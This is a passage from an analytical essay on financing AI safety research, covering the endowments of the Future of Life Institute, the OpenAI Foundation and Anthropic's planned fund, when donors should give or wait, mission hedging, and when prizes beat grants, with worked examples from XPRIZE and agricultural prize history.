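The institute lost $274 million on its assets in the first two years, or about two fifths of the gift's original value, leaving about $391 million of the gift. The gift reportedly consisted largely of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and selling a large amount of it pushes its price down. Other investments also fell in 2022, so the accounts do not show how much of the loss came from selling the tokens.

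Roughly half of the $379 million that the institute spent in 2022 went to organisations it had set up itself. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Habryka's Lightcone Commons, and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' filings, as summarised by Siviq and Cause IQ, show the money arriving in 2022. Up to $185 million went to other recipients. InfluenceWatch reports that the institute converted most of the gift into an endowment. This is true only if other recipients also hold money for the institute, because the $188 million that went to the two related organisations is a little less than half of what remained after the losses.

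The Lightcone Foundation now supports the institute. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to the institute that would match the institute's income if the foundation paid $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. The audited accounts show a further $45.2 million in 2025. Kindora appears to put the foundation's assets at about $174 million in a recent filing. At a 4 per cent real return, that could fund $45 million a year for little more than four years. The institute calls this money an endowment, but the spending in 2025 looks more like a spend-down, which would suit people who expect powerful AI soon.

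In 2025 the institute made $26.7 million in grants and spent $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5 million on staff. It has also funded work outside AI, including $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity conservation project. The institute's executive director sits on the boards of both Wise Ancestors and the Lightcone Foundation. The accounts disclose these connections, and a charity with a broad mission may reasonably support conservation. But the Lightcone Foundation, which is led by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, provided over 99 per cent of the institute's income in 2025. The gift freed the institute from relying on outside donors, who would have asked questions before renewing their support.

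### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That October, OpenAI completed a restructuring that left the foundation with about 26 per cent of the company. By the end of the year, this equity was worth about $140.2 billion, and the foundation held rights to further shares valued at $26.8 billion. Those rights probably include a warrant that OpenAI described when it restructured, which gives the foundation more shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If so, a sixth of the reported wealth cannot pay for research for a long time.

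The foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its name for work on the risks and disruptions of AI. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge has no time frame. In March 2026 the chair of the board, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year as an early part of the effort. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. The foundation is not a private foundation, so the 5 per cent rule does not apply. If it did, the foundation would have to give away more than $8 billion a year.

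AI safety competes for this money with several other programmes. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the $1 billion is to cover life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as AI resilience. The resilience programme includes biosecurity and children's use of AI alongside independent testing and basic research on model safety. In *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation adds $9.5 million to the 2025 community grants and commits a further $50 million in 2026. Observer lists two safety grants among the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave away in 2024: $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley.

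The foundation's control of OpenAI may matter more than its grants. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole business. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting quoted by WTOP News, thinks that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as how much the nonprofit gives away. On this view, the committee could do more good by holding back a dangerous model than the foundation could with a year's grants.

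But the people who would make that decision are close to the company. Taylor chairs both boards. Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI, and the head of the civil society programme was a vice president there. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, to its board and safety committee. He has long experience of alignment research and of testing AI models for the American government. He also led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

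The foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delaying a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity, more than half of what it has pledged to give away. A conscientious board could accept that loss, since its mission comes before its wealth, but it would still have to weigh the safety of one model against the cures and research that the money might have bought. An institute with a diversified portfolio does not face that choice.

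The nonprofit's past is also a reason for caution. Its reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit business and moved most of its work there. The new structure gives the nonprofit a far larger claim on the company's success, but its budget still depends on that company. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November 2026 and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections.

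### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

A charity controls OpenAI, but Anthropic would control its own planned fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* describes a limited liability company, wholly owned by Anthropic, that would receive 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion that Anthropic is worth.

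The board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent of the shares for each 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed the baseline or explained how it would count the steps. If the company's value tripled from the baseline and each step had to be 50 per cent above the last, the value would pass two steps (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), and the fund could reach 9 per cent of the shares. If each step were half of the baseline, the value would pass four, and the fund could reach 13 per cent.

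Anthropic says it set up the fund as a company rather than a charity so that the fund can make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) notes that Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic had not said who would choose the recipients or when payments would start. The 5 per cent differs from the roughly 20 per cent of shares that Anthropic describes as dedicated to the public good. NDTV's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Stock To A New 'Public Benefit' Fund* explains that the larger figure includes pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff.

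Outside safety researchers have little reason to count on this money yet. Anthropic's examples concern jobs and incomes, and it intends to keep its own safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. Even if the fund supported outside research, its recipients would depend on a company whose models they might need to criticise. Anthropic promises neither a minimum payout nor independent trustees in the announcement, and an endowment without them gives researchers no more security than an ordinary corporate grant.

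### Selling the shares

Both holders could depend less on a single company by selling some of their shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. To raise the $25 billion it has pledged, the OpenAI Foundation would have to sell about 18 per cent of its equity at its end-of-2025 value. It could do so without giving up control, which comes from its right to appoint directors and does not require a majority of the shares.

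The sale of an aircraft company turned the Howard Hughes Medical Institute into one of the largest private funders of biomedical research. Hughes created the institute in 1953 and gave it the company, with himself as the only trustee. It spent modestly on research while Hughes was alive. He died in 1976, and a Delaware court appointed new trustees in 1984. A year later they sold the company to General Motors for about $5 billion. The five-year appointments that Azoulay and his co-authors studied came after the sale.

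The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and funds a great deal of science from its profits, but this also exposes the foundation to the company's troubles. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, and the foundation's chair also became the company's chair. A large charity can survive such a fall if it spends a small share of its wealth each year, but it may have to focus on rescuing the business.

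Shares in an AI company, unlike those in an aircraft or drug company, will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety research may be most urgent. A foundation that sells its AI shares early gives up some of that potential gain, but it can still pay researchers if the company fails.

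## Should the money be spent now or invested for later?

A donor who has sold AI shares must still decide when to give researchers the money, and an endowment's trustees face the same decision every year. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers two alternatives to giving as soon as possible. A donor could save and give a larger sum later, or borrow to give more now if today's opportunities are good enough.

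### The case for waiting

Patient philanthropy means investing money for years, decades or even centuries, and giving it away when it can do the most good. At a real return of 5 per cent, $1 million becomes $11.5 million in 50 years. Later donors will probably also know more about which dangers are real and which remedies work. The economist Philip Trammell, who developed much of the case for patient philanthropy, argued in the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that these benefits outweigh the risks of financial loss and of changes in society's values.

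Trammell argues that impatient donors leave later needs underfunded. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two donors who support the same public good. They have fixed budgets and earn the same return, but one discounts the future more heavily. In a simple version, where each doubling of yearly spending adds the same benefit, a donor acting alone would each year spend a share of their capital equal to their discount rate.

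Suppose a patient donor has $100 million and a discount rate of 1 per cent, an impatient donor has $900 million and a discount rate of 10 per cent, and both earn 5 per cent. The patient donor wants their combined spending in the first year to be $10 million (1 per cent of $1 billion). The impatient donor is already spending $90 million, so the patient donor gives nothing. If the impatient donor kept spending 10 per cent a year, the patient donor would wait about 44 years before making a grant.

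The impatient donor can spend even faster, knowing that the patient donor will pay for the later years. In the equilibrium Trammell focuses on, the impatient donor pays for everything up to some date and the patient donor pays for everything after it. In this model, a law forcing a small patient donor to pay out a minimum each year would be almost as bad for that donor as confiscating the money.

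Donors differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Of the 377 who answered a question about patience, 44 per cent gave no less weight to a benefit merely because it came later, while 10 per cent discounted it by 5 per cent a year or more. But the model doesn't allow for early spending to make later spending more effective, or for a successful early grant to attract new donors. Both effects matter a great deal in AI safety.

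Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that recipients can invest too. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor households and they put it in an index fund, it grows as it would have in the donor's account. This objection to waiting is weaker for existential risk research, because many of the people it would protect do not exist yet and cannot save for themselves. A research institute could save on their behalf, though, if donors let it keep the capital.

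Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a fund based on these ideas, and Trammell sits on its management committee. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that the fund began with $1 million from early supporters. By November 2026 it had $3.2 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, most of it in a low-fee global share index. The committee is waiting for an extraordinary need or opportunity. Until then, it gives away less than 1 per cent of the fund each year to build a track record. The 2025 grant of $5,393, about 0.17 per cent of the fund, went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

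The fund is to become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. At a 5 per cent real return and without new gifts, it would take about 70 years to reach that sum, so for now its growth depends more on donors than on compounding. It is also too small to pay for the response to an AI safety emergency by itself, since it is worth less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in August 2026 alone.

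### The case for haste

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that some kinds of work are worth more early and others later. He thought that research on a specific danger suffers from "nearsightedness", because people cannot see distant threats clearly. Someone might spend ten years on the wrong risk or the wrong remedy, or solve a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

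Other work gains from an early start. A field's direction is easier to change before many people have committed their careers to it, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruitment compounds, because new members recruit others. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Funding this work is also a form of investment, in people instead of shares. The early grant to what became MATS probably did more for the field than investing the same sum in an index fund would have, though few grants turn out so well.

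Ord was less certain about what he called serial depth. Some research has stages that must be done one after another. If a safety method needs four stages of a year each and powerful AI is three years away, the work can't be finished in time, however much money is spent.

In 2014, Ord used surveys that gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. He recommended focusing more on building the field for a decade, then doing more research on specific risks in later decades. That decade is over, and many forecasts now give earlier dates, so his reasoning now supports funding direct research as well as recruitment.

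Money invested for later may also arrive after the decisive period. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* argues that large donors should give more now, and quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that by then people will be dead or will have lost, or will be winning with plenty of money available. The essay also argues that philanthropic funding will grow faster than AI shares. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI wealth will have grown tenfold too, and the gift will be 1 per cent of a trillion dollars a year. The example measures impact by a donor's share of total funding, which would be too pessimistic about waiting if larger budgets made possible projects that nobody can attempt today.

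*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* makes a similar argument to people who hold shares in AI companies. It estimated that safety-minded donors at the time had tens of billions of dollars but spent only hundreds of millions a year, partly because many could not easily sell their shares. It advised shareholders who planned to give to sell most of their equity and donate the proceeds before the rest of this wealth became available.

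Money donated now may not reach researchers soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that grantmakers are so scarce that much of the new money may take years to deploy. A donor who gives a large sum to a busy funder may only add to the money waiting to be granted, but one who can assess projects personally has a better reason to give quickly.

### A break-even rule

A small donor with a dollar to give can compare spending it now with investing it for a year. Investing is better only if

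(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − d) > 1

Here r is the return after inflation, and h is the chance that the money becomes useless during the year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists three dangers to include in h: extinction, expropriation, and "value drift", in which whoever controls the money stops caring about its purpose. In AI safety, h also includes the chance that the decisive period ends. Finally, d is the yearly fall in what a dollar achieves if it can still be used.

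With a return of 10 per cent, a 15 per cent chance of uselessness and no change in what a dollar achieves:

1.10 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.935

The donor should spend, because waiting loses 6.5 per cent of the money's expected value. With a 40 per cent return the answer changes:

1.40 × 0.85 × 1 = 1.19

Now the donor should wait. The two options are equally good at a return of about 17.6 per cent.

Both examples set d at zero, but it could easily be large. If impact depends on a donor's share of total funding, and that total doubles in a year, d is 50 per cent. Even the 40 per cent return is then far too low to justify waiting (1.40 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.595). If research becomes easier to target, d is negative. A tenfold improvement over 20 years, in line with Ord's guess about early research, would make d about −12 per cent a year, and the donor in the first example should wait (1.10 × 0.85 × 1.12 = 1.05).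 *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* favours waiting but concedes that nobody has a simple model or an empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

Donors who wait can also change their minds about what to fund. In a comment on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one reader gives an invented example in which waiting a year would require a 70 per cent return if the money had to go to the reader's current favourite project, but only 40 per cent if it could go to anything, since something better might turn up. Another commenter replies that donors learn mostly from what the field does in the meantime, and that the field can do more if they spend now.

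### Opposite advice from the forecasts of 2026

For AI safety, h depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives. According to a summary of *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026), people with short timelines now expect it within 2 to 5 years, and long timelines have shrunk to 10 to 20 years. The table assumes that money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, that the chance of arrival is the same every year, and that d is zero.

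| Years until there is an even chance that AI has arrived | h | Value of $1 invested for a year at 10% | Return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | $0.78 | 41% |
| 5 | 13% | $0.96 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% | $1.03 | 7% |
| 20 | 3% | $1.06 | 4% |

With a 10 per cent return, a donor who expects AI in five years should spend now, and one who expects it in ten should wait, so a modest disagreement about dates is enough to reverse the advice.

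Individual forecasters are uncertain too. *Broad Timelines* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project and is known for short timelines, sees a 28 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. On the table's assumptions, this makes h about 11 per cent a year until January 2029 and 15 per cent a year during the next term.

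Ord advises planning for the whole range of possible AI timelines and balancing urgent work with slower projects that compound. He points out that a book with a one in five chance of appearing too late keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. A commenter on his essay thinks most people should instead concentrate on short timelines. The commenter puts about a 50 per cent chance on full automation of AI research within five years, and thinks that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives later. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that such work has special advantages, partly because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that donors should consider both how likely each timeline is and how much difference their money could make in it.

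People who expect AI soon can also disagree about when to give. MacAskill has advised large donors to invest now and give most of their money during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress. *Contra MacAskill* reports his draft estimate that a large donor might give 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and suggests 30 to 50 per cent instead. A donor with a philanthropic budget of $1 billion would give $50 million by that date under MacAskill's estimate, and $300 million to $500 million under the paper's.

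MacAskill expects high returns from AI investments (a high r) and thinks money will buy more once AI systems can do people's work (a negative d). His critics fear that humans will have lost much of their influence by then (a high h). MacAskill makes an exception for spending now that would help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. His critics agree with this exception but think it covers much of what donors would fund anyway, because new organisations need years to grow and earn trust.

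### Where the rule misleads

The rule suits a small donor who cares only about average results. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 180 per cent or lose everything. Its average return is 40 per cent, so the rule favours waiting. But if the donor provides most of a field's money, and the benefit grows only with the square root of spending, the average benefit of waiting is 0.5 × √2.8, or about 0.84, times the benefit of spending now. The chance that the money becomes useless lowers this average further.

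Falling returns to scale also mean that large donors should rarely spend everything or nothing. Suppose a field's only funder has $100 million to divide between this year and next, the benefit in each year grows with the square root of spending, and h is 15 per cent. The best plan is to spend about $56 million this year if the return is 10 per cent, and about $50 million if it is 40 per cent. Under the rule, a small donor should spend now in the first case and invest in the second, but the large donor's plan hardly changes.

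A third problem arises if r and h move together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI advances fast, in which case an AI fund gains 80 per cent but the money has a 30 per cent chance of becoming useless. If AI advances slowly, the fund gains nothing and the money is safe. The averages are still 40 per cent and 15 per cent, which give 1.19 in the rule. The true figure is lower:

(0.5 × 1.80 × 0.70) + (0.5 × 1.00 × 1.00) = 1.13

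The fund does best when the donor is least likely to be able to use the money. But any money that can still be used might do much more good if AI advances fast. In this example, if each usable dollar did 50 per cent more good in that case, the figure would rise to 1.45.

### Mission hedging

A charity can deliberately invest more than an ordinary investor would in companies that profit when the problem it fights gets worse, so that it has more money when it needs more. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), and contrasts it with selling objectionable shares on principle and with ignoring what the companies do.

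Suppose an anti-smoking charity runs a campaign that makes one smoker in a thousand quit for every $1 million spent. Next year there may be 10 million smokers or 20 million, with equal probability, so $1 million will persuade either 10,000 or 20,000 people. An index fund gains 10 per cent either way. Tobacco shares gain 40 per cent if smoking is high and lose 20 per cent if it is low, so they also gain 10 per cent on average. The expected number of people who quit for each $1 million invested is:

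Index fund: 1.1 × 15,000 = 16,500

Tobacco shares: (0.5 × 1.4 × 20,000) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 10,000) = 18,000

The general formula in Roth Tran's 2017 working paper has two parts. If M is the good that an extra dollar does, and D is the amount by which the tobacco shares' return exceeds the index fund's, moving a small sum into tobacco changes the expected benefit per dollar by

average(M) × average(D) + Cov(M, D)

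In the example, the average returns are equal, so the first part is zero and the whole gain comes from the covariance, the tendency of the shares to do well when money is more useful. There would be no gain if the campaign persuaded the same number of people however many smokers there were, unless each additional smoker did more harm than the last. A hedger need not put everything into one industry. In an oil example in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, an ordinary investor holds 10 per cent of the portfolio in an oil company and a hedger holds 19 per cent.

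AI safety donors could hedge by holding AI shares, and *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* describes AI safety as one of the strategy's most promising uses. One drawback is that the donor ties money to a particular cause and may later decide that another matters more.

AI shares may also track the danger too loosely to work as a hedge. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tested this with data up to 2022. Across industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns was only about 0.2, and close to zero after allowing for the wider market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The essay concluded that a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money would usually do more good. It also argued that AI shares would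 look better to a donor who expected them to beat the market, but that is a reason to buy them as an investment, not as a hedge. AI has since become a much larger business, so newer data might show a closer link.

AI safety donors as a group may already rely too much on shares in AI companies as a hedge against fast AI progress. Many of them own such shares or expect gifts from people who do. If AI advances fast, they will all have more to give at once, so a new donor's dollar will add less. That donor could help more by holding assets that keep their value if AI companies fail. Money can also arrive too late to be useful, especially if it is in private shares that are hard to sell.

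Critics also object that investing in AI companies speeds up AI development. The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) notes that there is little evidence that one foundation's trades with other investors affect a company's finances. But when a donor buys new shares from a private AI company, the company receives the money and can spend it on building more powerful models. The donor cannot be sure that the company would have raised the same sum elsewhere.

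### Waiting in a donor-advised fund

American donors who want to wait often use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. They give the money irrevocably, take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. The yearly payout rule for private foundations does not apply to these accounts, so money can stay there for decades.

Trammell, citing a 2020 report, puts the total held in American donor-advised funds at almost $150 billion and notes that payouts had not risen as quickly as contributions. Critics say the funds are withholding charitable money without justification, and in 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill to impose payout requirements. Trammell's model offers a more sympathetic explanation, in which patient donors have good reason to hold back when others are spending too fast. But the model cannot show how many account holders are following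 such a plan and how many simply haven't decided.

The irrevocable gift does protect against one part of h, the chance that people who only intend to give may change their minds. Partly for this reason, *Give Later*, by Eva Vivalt, an economist on the committee of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, supports paying into such an account now and giving the money out later. Giving now can also encourage others to give.

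*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* warns that the accounts that offer this protection can give only to tax-deductible charities, which may do only a limited amount of lobbying. It argues that some political work would do far more good, even after allowing for the tax advantage. One commenter on the essay had put a large part of their wealth into such an account a year earlier and regretted it for this reason. Another suggested a swap, in which the account funds a charity that a second donor wants to support, and that donor gives the same amount to a political group.

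A donor who might otherwise delay forever can set a date for spending all the money and tell other funders the date. Some of the money could also fund a prize and stay invested until somebody meets the prize's goal.

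## When does a prize do better than a grant?

Unlike a grantmaker, the sponsor of an inducement prize doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but it does have to describe success in advance and recognise it later. In the 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that the new wave of AI donors should consider using prizes to fund more research.

A prize suits a goal that the sponsor can write down and a result that judges can check easily. Formal mathematical proofs meet both conditions, since a computer can check in minutes one that took people years to find. A prize also works better when the sponsor can't predict who will win, because otherwise it could give the best team a grant. Entrants need enough money to work unpaid until they win.

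Loose terms can hurt both the winner and the sponsor of a prize. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could find a ship's longitude. According to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work, but a dispute over the conditions delayed even partial payment until 1773. A sponsor may also have to pay for something that meets the rules but is useless.

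### How many teams enter, and what they spend

For a prize, the break-even rule for pull funding becomes an entry condition, with V as the purse, p as a team's chance of winning it and c as the team's costs:

p × V ≥ c

Every rival lowers p, so the purse has to cover the losers' work as well as the winner's. Suppose twenty equally good teams compete, one of them is sure to win, and each spends $200,000:

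Smallest purse that attracts all twenty: $200,000 / 0.05 = $4 million

Total spending by the teams: 20 × $200,000 = $4 million

A twenty-first team would win only about $190,000 on average, less than the $200,000 it would spend, so it would stay out. A purse of $8 million would attract up to forty teams, which together would spend up to $8 million. The extra money is well spent only if the newcomers bring different ideas.

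The purse has to be larger if everyone might fail. Suppose each of the twenty teams has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving the problem, which leaves a 36 per cent chance that nobody does. Each team's chance of winning falls to 3.2 per cent, because several teams may succeed and only one can win, so the purse has to rise to about $6.2 million. The sponsor pays it only 64 per cent of the time, so the average payment is still $4 million.

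A funder that can identify the promising teams saves money by giving grants. If it can narrow the twenty teams to five without losing the eventual winner, it can fund all five for $1 million. If it cannot tell the teams apart, grants to all twenty cost $4 million, the same as the prize, and someone also has to read the proposals. Prizes therefore have the greatest advantage where reviewers are worst at ranking applicants.

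The entry condition assumes that a team can afford to lose. In the example, nineteen teams each lose $200,000, a loss that a large company could easily absorb but that would ruin most independent researchers. A prize therefore selects for wealth and willingness to take risks as well as ability. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants, as SFF does with its prize for inspections between AI laboratories. Investors could also fund teams in return for a share of any winnings.

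### Duplicated work and kept secrets

A prize that attracts twenty teams with different approaches is useful to a sponsor who doesn't know which approach will work. But the teams may all have to build the same software or repeat the same failed experiment before their work diverges. A grantmaker who sees five proposals for the same tool can fund one and ask that team to share it.

Competitors for a prize have reason not to share their findings. Suppose twenty evenly matched teams are competing for $4 million, and one discovers a trick that would double its chance of winning from 5 to 10 per cent. Keeping the trick secret is worth $200,000 to that team in expected winnings. If it publishes the trick, every rival improves equally and its own chance goes back to 5 per cent. A researcher on a grant loses nothing by publishing and may find it easier to get the next grant.

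Delaney's remedy is to pay smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found. Contestants sometimes share credit without such a rule, though this is easier when the prize is a few thousand dollars than when it is $4 million. In a comment under *ELK first round contest winners*, a researcher who had won an early award in an alignment contest said he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without another person's comment. He split the credit for that half equally with the commenter, and so suggested passing on 25 per cent of his prize.

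A large prize can also draw people away from more important problems. In AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce, the lost work could be worth more than the prize money.

### A century of agricultural prizes

Brunt and his co-authors studied a whole system of prizes, whereas most arguments about prizes rest on famous cases, which tend to be the successes. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered money and medals for better farm machinery at its annual shows. It announced the categories a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring how much force a horse needed to pull each plough. Over the century, 15,032 inventions competed and 1,986 won awards.

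The economists compared entries and patents within each category of machine between years with larger and smaller prizes. The society might have offered more in areas where inventors were already making progress, which could make this comparison misleading. The economists therefore paid special attention to 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed timetable, regardless of recent inventions.

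Over the full century, doubling the prize money in a category raised the number of entrants by about 7 per cent, and each extra medal raised it by about 12 per cent. The number of prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same raised the number of entrants by 23 per cent, but raising the average value slightly reduced it.

The effect on invention itself is less certain. The best evidence that prizes increased it comes from the 17 rotation years, when an extra medal was associated with about 8 per cent more patents in the category and a gold medal with 12 to 16 per cent more, though only a handful of gold medals were awarded. Doubling the cash added less than 1 per cent. Across the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect on patents.

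Inventors might have moved from one kind of machine to another to chase the prizes. The 2011 working paper found no sign that they were more likely to switch into a category with a prize, and patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions. It concluded that switching could not explain the increase. However, the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), attributes part of the increase to switching. Some inventors may also have delayed a patent to fit the timetable, or patented a machine only because they were about to show it in public.

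The cash did not cover the inventors' costs. On average, a prize was worth about a third of the price of one winning machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even winners lost money. Inventors entered because the society's approval helped them sell machines. AI safety researchers have few customers, but a respected prize could still help them get a job or a grant.

Checking the entries was expensive, even though a plough is much easier to test than a theory. The society's trials cost about £2,000 in 1878, while its cash prizes averaged only about £150 a show over the century, in 1871 prices. Careful testing also allowed the society to withhold a prize when no entry worked well enough, as it did in 1877 with a gold medal for a machine that could cut and bind corn. It left the competition open, and the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won the next year with an improved machine.

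### Three XPRIZEs

The XPRIZE Foundation, an American charity, runs prizes that are many times larger. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a privately financed spacecraft that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* reports that 26 teams from seven countries spent over $100 million between them. A team led by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan won in 2004, eight years after the competition was launched.

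The average team spent almost $4 million, while the prize money averaged $385,000 per team. Most of their motivation must have come from other sources, such as publicity, the hope of building a business, a love of spaceflight or overconfidence about winning. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded Rutan's team, and Richard Branson later licensed its technology for Virgin Galactic.

Supporters of prizes often describe competitors' spending as leverage, since a $10 million prize drew $100 million. This is a good bargain for a sponsor that counts only its own money. For society, the $100 million is a cost, because the engineers could have worked on something else. An AI safety prize that attracted idle money or people from other industries would enlarge the field, but one that attracted existing safety researchers would mostly move them from one safety project to another.

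The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, had equally clear rules. According to CBS News' *Google Lunar XPRIZE Competition Ends After 10 Years, With No Winner*, a team had to land a craft on the moon, move it 500 metres and send back images and data to win the grand prize. That prize was $20 million of a $30 million purse. In 2018 XPRIZE concluded that none of the five finalists would launch before the deadline, and blamed problems with fundraising, technology and regulation. It had paid more than $6 million for milestones, while the teams and the companies behind them had raised more than $300 million.

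The sponsor lost little when the lunar prize failed, but investors and engineers had spent years on it. They may have learned something useful, and XPRIZE points to new space companies in several countries, but nobody knows how many would have existed anyway. An unclaimed prize can also lead to a better one. Delaney cites DARPA's driverless car races. No car finished the 2004 race for $1 million. DARPA doubled the prize, and five cars finished the next year's race.

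XPRIZE's largest competition offered $100 million from Elon Musk's foundation for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air or oceans. XPRIZE (2025) counts more than 1,300 teams from over 88 countries and reports that half the teams formed specifically to compete. This is the best evidence among the three that a large prize can bring in new people. XPRIZE also helped entrants who lacked capital by paying $15 million for early demonstrations and $5 million to student teams.

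Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on fields in India, where the rock absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers, won the $50 million grand prize. Three runners-up received $15 million, $8 million and $5 million. Two other teams received $1 million each for coming closest to the requirements in the ocean and air categories.

Each of the top four teams removed more than 1,000 tonnes in a year. But XPRIZE wanted a method that could remove billions of tonnes, so judges also had to assess estimates of what each method would cost at a far larger scale. According to Scientific American, the whole industry had removed about 650,000 tons since 2019, less than two gas power plants emit in a year. The competition paid for a demonstration and a credible plan because removal on the scale XPRIZE wanted was still too far off.

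### Prizes for work already done

A recognition prize is a form of retroactive funding that honours finished work, so its main benefit must come from its effect on others. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) looked for this effect in over 11,000 topics from 19 disciplines. According to Times Higher Education's *Research areas that win science prizes ‘see 40 per cent growth’*, the researchers linked more than 400 prizes, awarded almost 3,000 times between 1970 and 2007, to the winners' subjects. They then compared each subject with others that had grown at a similar rate before the award.

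Jin and colleagues found that in the first five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics produced 40 per cent more papers than the comparison topics and attracted 37 per cent more new scientists. Differences in research funding did not explain the gap. The growth was larger when the prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money.

Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow quickly. Matching topics by their past growth cannot rule this out, just as past publications could not fully account for the skill of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's selectors. Growth in one topic can also draw researchers away from others, since a scientist who moves into a field usually stops working on something else.

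The findings still offer some support for an annual AI safety award. One contest organiser has proposed that a panel of trusted people choose the best technical, policy and recruitment work each year, with prestige as the main reward. Such an award could help outsiders see what the field has achieved. But in a small field, it could also draw too many newcomers to whichever topic the panel favoured last year.

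### What AI safety contests have achieved

AI safety and its neighbouring fields have run prize contests since 2017, mostly for ideas, essays and data rather than working products.

| Contest | Money offered | Entries and awards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | $5,000 at first, then more | 99 entries over four rounds, 17 awards, $60,000 | Organisers stopped when entries fell |
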